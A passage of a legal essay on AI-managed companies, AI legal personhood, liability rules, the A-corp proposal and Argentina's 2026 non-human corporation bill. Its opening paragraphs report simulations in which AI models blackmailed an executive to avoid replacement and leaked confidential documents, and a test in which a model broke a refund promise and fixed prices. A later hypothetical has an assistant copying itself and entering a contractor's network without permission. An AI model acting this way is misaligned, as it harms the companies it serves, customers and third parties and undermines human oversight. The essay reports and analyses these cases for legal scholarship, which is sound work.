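Armour and Eidenmüller expect agency problems to recede, but this depends on software following its goal function faithfully. The AI shopkeeper failed to do so, giving away profit whenever customers pressed it.

Anthropic found a more serious kind of disloyalty in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a set of simulations with 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email for a fictional company. In one scenario, emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan, and in one version Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs. In another scenario, the company's strategy moved away from the goal in the model's instructions, and some models leaked confidential documents to outsiders who shared the original goal.

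Anthropic designed these scenarios to leave the models few other options, and reported no such behaviour in real use. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often models would do this in a business. But the results show that software can act against the company that uses it, a possibility Armour and Eidenmüller did not consider when they wrote that automated decisions "do not lack fidelity". The leaks are especially relevant to a company that needs to change its goals after appointing an AI board.

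A test by Andon Labs in early 2026 produced the opposite result. Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It made more money than any earlier model, but it also promised a customer a refund that it never paid and arranged with competing machines to fix prices. The owner of such a business would have had little to complain about, because the customers bore the cost. This outcome is much closer to what Armour and Eidenmüller expected of companies without directors.

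## Legal personhood, AI-run companies and who pays for harm

People harmed by an AI-run business need someone to sue, and whom they can sue depends on what the law treats as a legal person. Three different proposals are often called AI personhood. In the first, AI runs a company that humans own. In the second, it controls a company with no human owners, like Bayern's zero-member LLC. In the third, the software is itself a legal person.

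Armour and Eidenmüller wrote about AI running a company that humans own. In their account, the company remains the legal person and is responsible for what its software does. They also assumed that the company has shareholders, even when it is no longer a subsidiary. Shareholders take the profits and might be made to pay for harm, whereas a company without owners can offer victims only its own assets and insurance.

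### Should AI itself be a legal person?

In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2025), Robert Rhee, a law professor at the University of Florida, argued that the law could one day make AI a legal person so that it could manage firms. Today, firms own or rent the AI they use, like any other equipment. Rhee would treat the AI as a separate person that could manage the firm, much as the law already lets one company manage another as its general partner.

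In a draft of the article, Rhee (2024) required that the AI be able to distinguish itself from everything else, think without detailed human control, learn in pursuit of its goals, and act on what it has learned. Rhee expected investors to benefit. If the firm went bankrupt, its creditors could not seize the AI, because the firm would not own it. The AI would be liable for its own conduct, and the firm would have no human managers to hold liable.

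The loss of a restraint worried Armour and Eidenmüller, but Rhee counts it as a saving for investors. Rhee recognised that an AI would start with no money to pay damages, so he proposed that it register with the federal government, carry insurance or have another source of funds, and be easy to remove. But if an insurer pays, victims could get the same protection by suing an insured company, and making the AI a legal person would give them another defendant but no more money.

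Rhee also thought AI could be a better manager than a human because it would be free of carelessness, greed and divided loyalty. The simulations in which models leaked their employer's documents are evidence against this. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee took a stricter position: nothing should run a firm unless the law can hold it to duties and make it accountable.

Rhee would allow AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations, such as partnerships and LLCs. He reasoned that corporations affect society more, and that nobody knows whether AI will have a moral conscience. This is a crude way to limit harm, since a driverless taxi is equally dangerous whether a corporation or an LLC owns it.

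Rhee's reading of Delaware law also casts doubt on one route to a company without directors. Armour and Eidenmüller mention LoPucki's view that a corporation's founding document can abolish its board. Rhee thinks the document can restrict a board's powers, but that only close corporations, which have few shareholders, can do without a board. Otherwise the rule that directors must be human would be pointless, because any founder could avoid it. Delaware's courts have not settled the question. Rhee also rejects Bayern's zero-member LLC, arguing that the statutes allow an LLC to lack members only until it finds a new member.

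When Rhee reviews earlier work on AI managers, he discusses LoPucki, Bayern, Martin Petrin, Sergio Gramitto Ricci and Carla Reyes, but not Armour and Eidenmüller.

### One rule for every AI-run company?

Reyes, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, began *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021) with a story about the Personless Corporation, which the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen published in 1986. The company buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and hands its management to computers. It can still enforce contracts, own property and support political candidates. Dan-Cohen argued that its legal status would hardly change.

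Reyes observed that blockchain and machine learning had made something close to an AI-run company possible. She complained that scholars of corporate personhood and scholars of AI personhood rarely read each other's work, and that both tended to treat very different systems alike. People still choose a system's data, design its calculations and decide how to use the results, so Reyes wanted the law to fit how people actually use each system. For example, a program that carries out fixed payment rules may need different treatment from one that decides which business to enter.

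This is a fair warning against treating "AI" as one thing. But a victim needs to know whom to sue, and an insurer needs to know what it covers, before a court has studied the system. Armour and Eidenmüller's single liability rule is simpler, and the minimum insurance they propose can still vary between businesses. Reyes's introduction cites Bayern, LoPucki and Scherer on companies run by software, but not Armour and Eidenmüller.

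### The A-corp

Rhee's proposal requires an AI to be a distinct entity, which is hard to establish. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagine a person who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from other developers. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the software no longer exists, and nobody can tell which system decided to use the contractor's network or for whom.

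Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which means tracing what an AI does to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which means telling AI agents apart by their goals so that a penalty affects the one that misbehaved. They think the law needs both, because even a careful owner cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does.

They explain thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both are content as long as either succeeds, punishing only one will not work, because the other can carry on. Anyone applying the law therefore has to know whether they are dealing with one set of goals or two.

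Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person that humans own and AI systems run. Many American states let an LLC keep its owners secret, but an A-corp would have to disclose its owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once publicly recorded.

The owner gives an AI manager a digital key. The manager can give other systems limited powers, such as permission to spend up to $100, and a bank can check those powers against a public registry. Anything a system does with a valid permission counts as an act of the A-corp, which cannot avoid liability by blaming an agent. This solves the problem of thin identity without anyone having to decide how many AIs were involved.

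For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on control through resources. An AI agent needs money and computing power whatever its goals are, and the A-corp would hold both. Damages would leave its managers with less to work with, giving them a reason to avoid causing harm. They would also have a reason to give wide powers only to systems that share their goals, because other systems would compete for the A-corp's money until it ran out. The A-corps that survived would tend to behave like single agents with consistent goals.

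The method for tracing responsibility is the stronger half of the proposal. Websites already prove their identity with similar digital certificates. Armour and Eidenmüller objected to making shareholders pay partly because owners can hide behind chains of foreign companies, and disclosure would also weaken that objection.

The argument about resources is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that human owners could take all the money out and close the company, in which case careful management would gain the AI nothing. The threat of damages is also weak when an A-corp has few assets. Suppose a shortcut saves an A-corp $10,000 and leaves it with $60,000, but has a 5 per cent chance of causing $2 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000. The A-corp can lose only its $60,000, so its expected loss is $3,000, and an AI manager that maximizes only money will take the shortcut.

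Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer providing $1 million of cover would expect the shortcut to cost it up to $50,000, and would raise the premium by more than the A-corp saves. This works only if the insurer can find out about the shortcut, which the A-corp's record of who authorised each act might help it do.

Arbel and colleagues reject LoPucki's view that companies run by algorithms would mostly be useful for crime. They cite Bayern, Reyes and Petrin but do not discuss Armour and Eidenmüller's essay, though its case for insurance would fill a gap in their proposal.

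### Who should pay?

The table applies four answers to the earlier example of a driverless taxi whose company has $50,000 and causes $2 million of harm.

| Who pays | Proposal | What the victims recover |
|---|---|---|
| The company and its insurer | Armour and Eidenmüller | $1.05 million, if the policy covers $1 million |
| The AI vendor | Petrin, as Armour and Eidenmüller describe him | Up to $2 million, if the vendor can pay |
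| The A-corp from its own assets | Arbel and colleagues | $50,000, unless a court also makes the owner pay |
| The human promoter | Argentina's 2026 bill | Depends on what the promoter can pay |

In 2019, Petrin expected that software would replace human boards and that its vendors would, in effect, supply board services. Armour and Eidenmüller attribute to him a proposal to hold these vendors liable. In reply, they repeated that the company using the software can usually prevent harm more cheaply, and added that to hold the vendor liable, a court would have to disregard any limit on liability in its contract with the company.

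The point about contracts is weak when the victim is a stranger, such as a pedestrian, who has not agreed to the vendor's terms. Those terms would not normally limit the pedestrian's claim. They matter more if the taxi company or its insurer pays the pedestrian and then tries to recover the money from the vendor.

The argument about prevention has also become weaker. Armour and Eidenmüller had in mind companies that design and train much of their own software. In a footnote, they accepted that the manufacturer of a self-driving car can prevent accidents most cheaply. A company that rents a general-purpose AI agent is in some ways like the car's owner, since it can choose the agent's instructions and limits but usually cannot retrain the model. The vendor is better placed to correct a fault that affects thousands of customers.

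But the vendor does not decide how many taxis are on the road or what they are told to do. Victims would probably do best to claim against the company and its insurer, who could then recover from the vendor if the model was at fault. That would keep the main advantage of Armour and Eidenmüller's rule, which is that victims do not have to work out what went wrong inside the software.

Arbel and colleagues chose limited liability for A-corps partly to encourage people to use them. Owners could still be liable for their own wrongdoing or for giving the company too little capital, though the New York taxi case shows how uncertain liability for too little capital is. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept wider liability, even unlimited liability, if experience showed a need for it.

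### Will countries compete to have the weakest rules?

Any of these rules could fail if founders can register elsewhere. Armour and Eidenmüller predicted a race to the bottom because many countries had made AI investment a priority, and harsh regulation does not attract investors. They mentioned Swiss fears that Zug, a centre for cryptocurrency firms, would lose business to countries with laxer laws. This evidence was indirect, since no country was yet competing to register companies without human managers.

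The real seat theory, which applies the law of the place where a company's daily management happens, would not stop such a race. If directors in Berlin run a company registered on an island with lenient laws, a court applying the theory would use German law. But if software runs the company, the founders can move its management to the island too, and the court would then use the island's law.

A court could look for the people who can change the software's instructions. That would work for a self-driving subsidiary with a parent company in Berlin, but not for an algorithmic entity that nobody can alter.

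Armour and Eidenmüller recommended legal tools to Delaware, including applications that the state would design with AI developers for its own law. By showing that the market could meet companies' needs, Delaware might discourage federal or international regulation. They were unsure that this would work, because much depends on how easily the federal government can intervene. The plan would serve Delaware's interests better than those of accident victims, who do not choose where a company registers.

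Rhee notes that other American states, Wyoming and Tennessee, already let software called smart contracts manage certain LLCs, and that the members of these LLCs owe no fiduciary duties (duties of loyalty and care) to the company or one another. These laws were written for blockchain businesses, but they show that states will change company law to attract a new industry.

Arbel and colleagues offer a better answer than harmonised company law to jurisdictions that compete for companies by loosening their rules. They would require AI agents that do significant business to use a registered A-corp, and require the businesses dealing with those agents to check that they do. A company could still register on an island with loose rules, but it would need to meet American standards to reach American customers or buy computing power in the United States.

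The same approach could stop founders from avoiding compulsory insurance by registering abroad. A city could require insurance for every driverless taxi on its streets, wherever the owner is registered. Such a requirement is much harder to enforce against a company that only sells software online from another country.

### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina's 2026 bill tests the forecast. It would create the non-human corporation, a company that is run by AI agents and can exist without human shareholders. This goes further than Armour and Eidenmüller, who assumed there would be shareholders. It would also openly give founders what Bayern tried to obtain through gaps in LLC law.

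But the bill still requires a human representative and a human promoter (the person who sets up the company), and it makes the promoter answerable for harm the company causes. Victims therefore have someone to pursue even when the company has no shareholders.

But a promoter is a poor substitute for an insurer. If the taxi company's promoter had $300,000, the victims would recover at most $350,000 of their $2 million. Founders might also pay someone with few assets to act as promoter. The rule would make a wealthy promoter careful, but it would not ensure that victims are paid unless the promoter or the company also had to carry insurance.

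The bill therefore supports only part of the forecast. It shows that a government may offer AI companies a legal form that most countries do not. But the bill does not simply relax the rules, because personal liability for a promoter is stricter than the limited liability that founders of ordinary companies have. A race would also require other countries to respond with weaker rules.

### Laws that point the other way

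Idaho and Utah, by contrast, have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law also denies personhood to animals and features of the environment. Utah's 2024 law forbids the state's government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by also barring AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

Laws against AI personhood would block Rhee's proposal but would not affect most of Armour and Eidenmüller's argument, in which the legal person is the company. A ban on AI systems holding company office is more relevant to their argument, but a company could comply and still let software make the decisions by having a human director approve whatever the software recommends.

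Older company laws have a similar effect. Rhee points out that Britain requires every company to have at least one human director. Armour and Eidenmüller thought the usual argument for such rules, that they make companies transparent and accountable, was weak. They noted that many countries already let a company, rather than a human, serve as a general partner. But requiring a human director would preserve some of the personal liability that a self-driving corporation lacks. Even so, a director who merely signs what the software proposes may lack the knowledge to prevent harm and the assets to pay for it.
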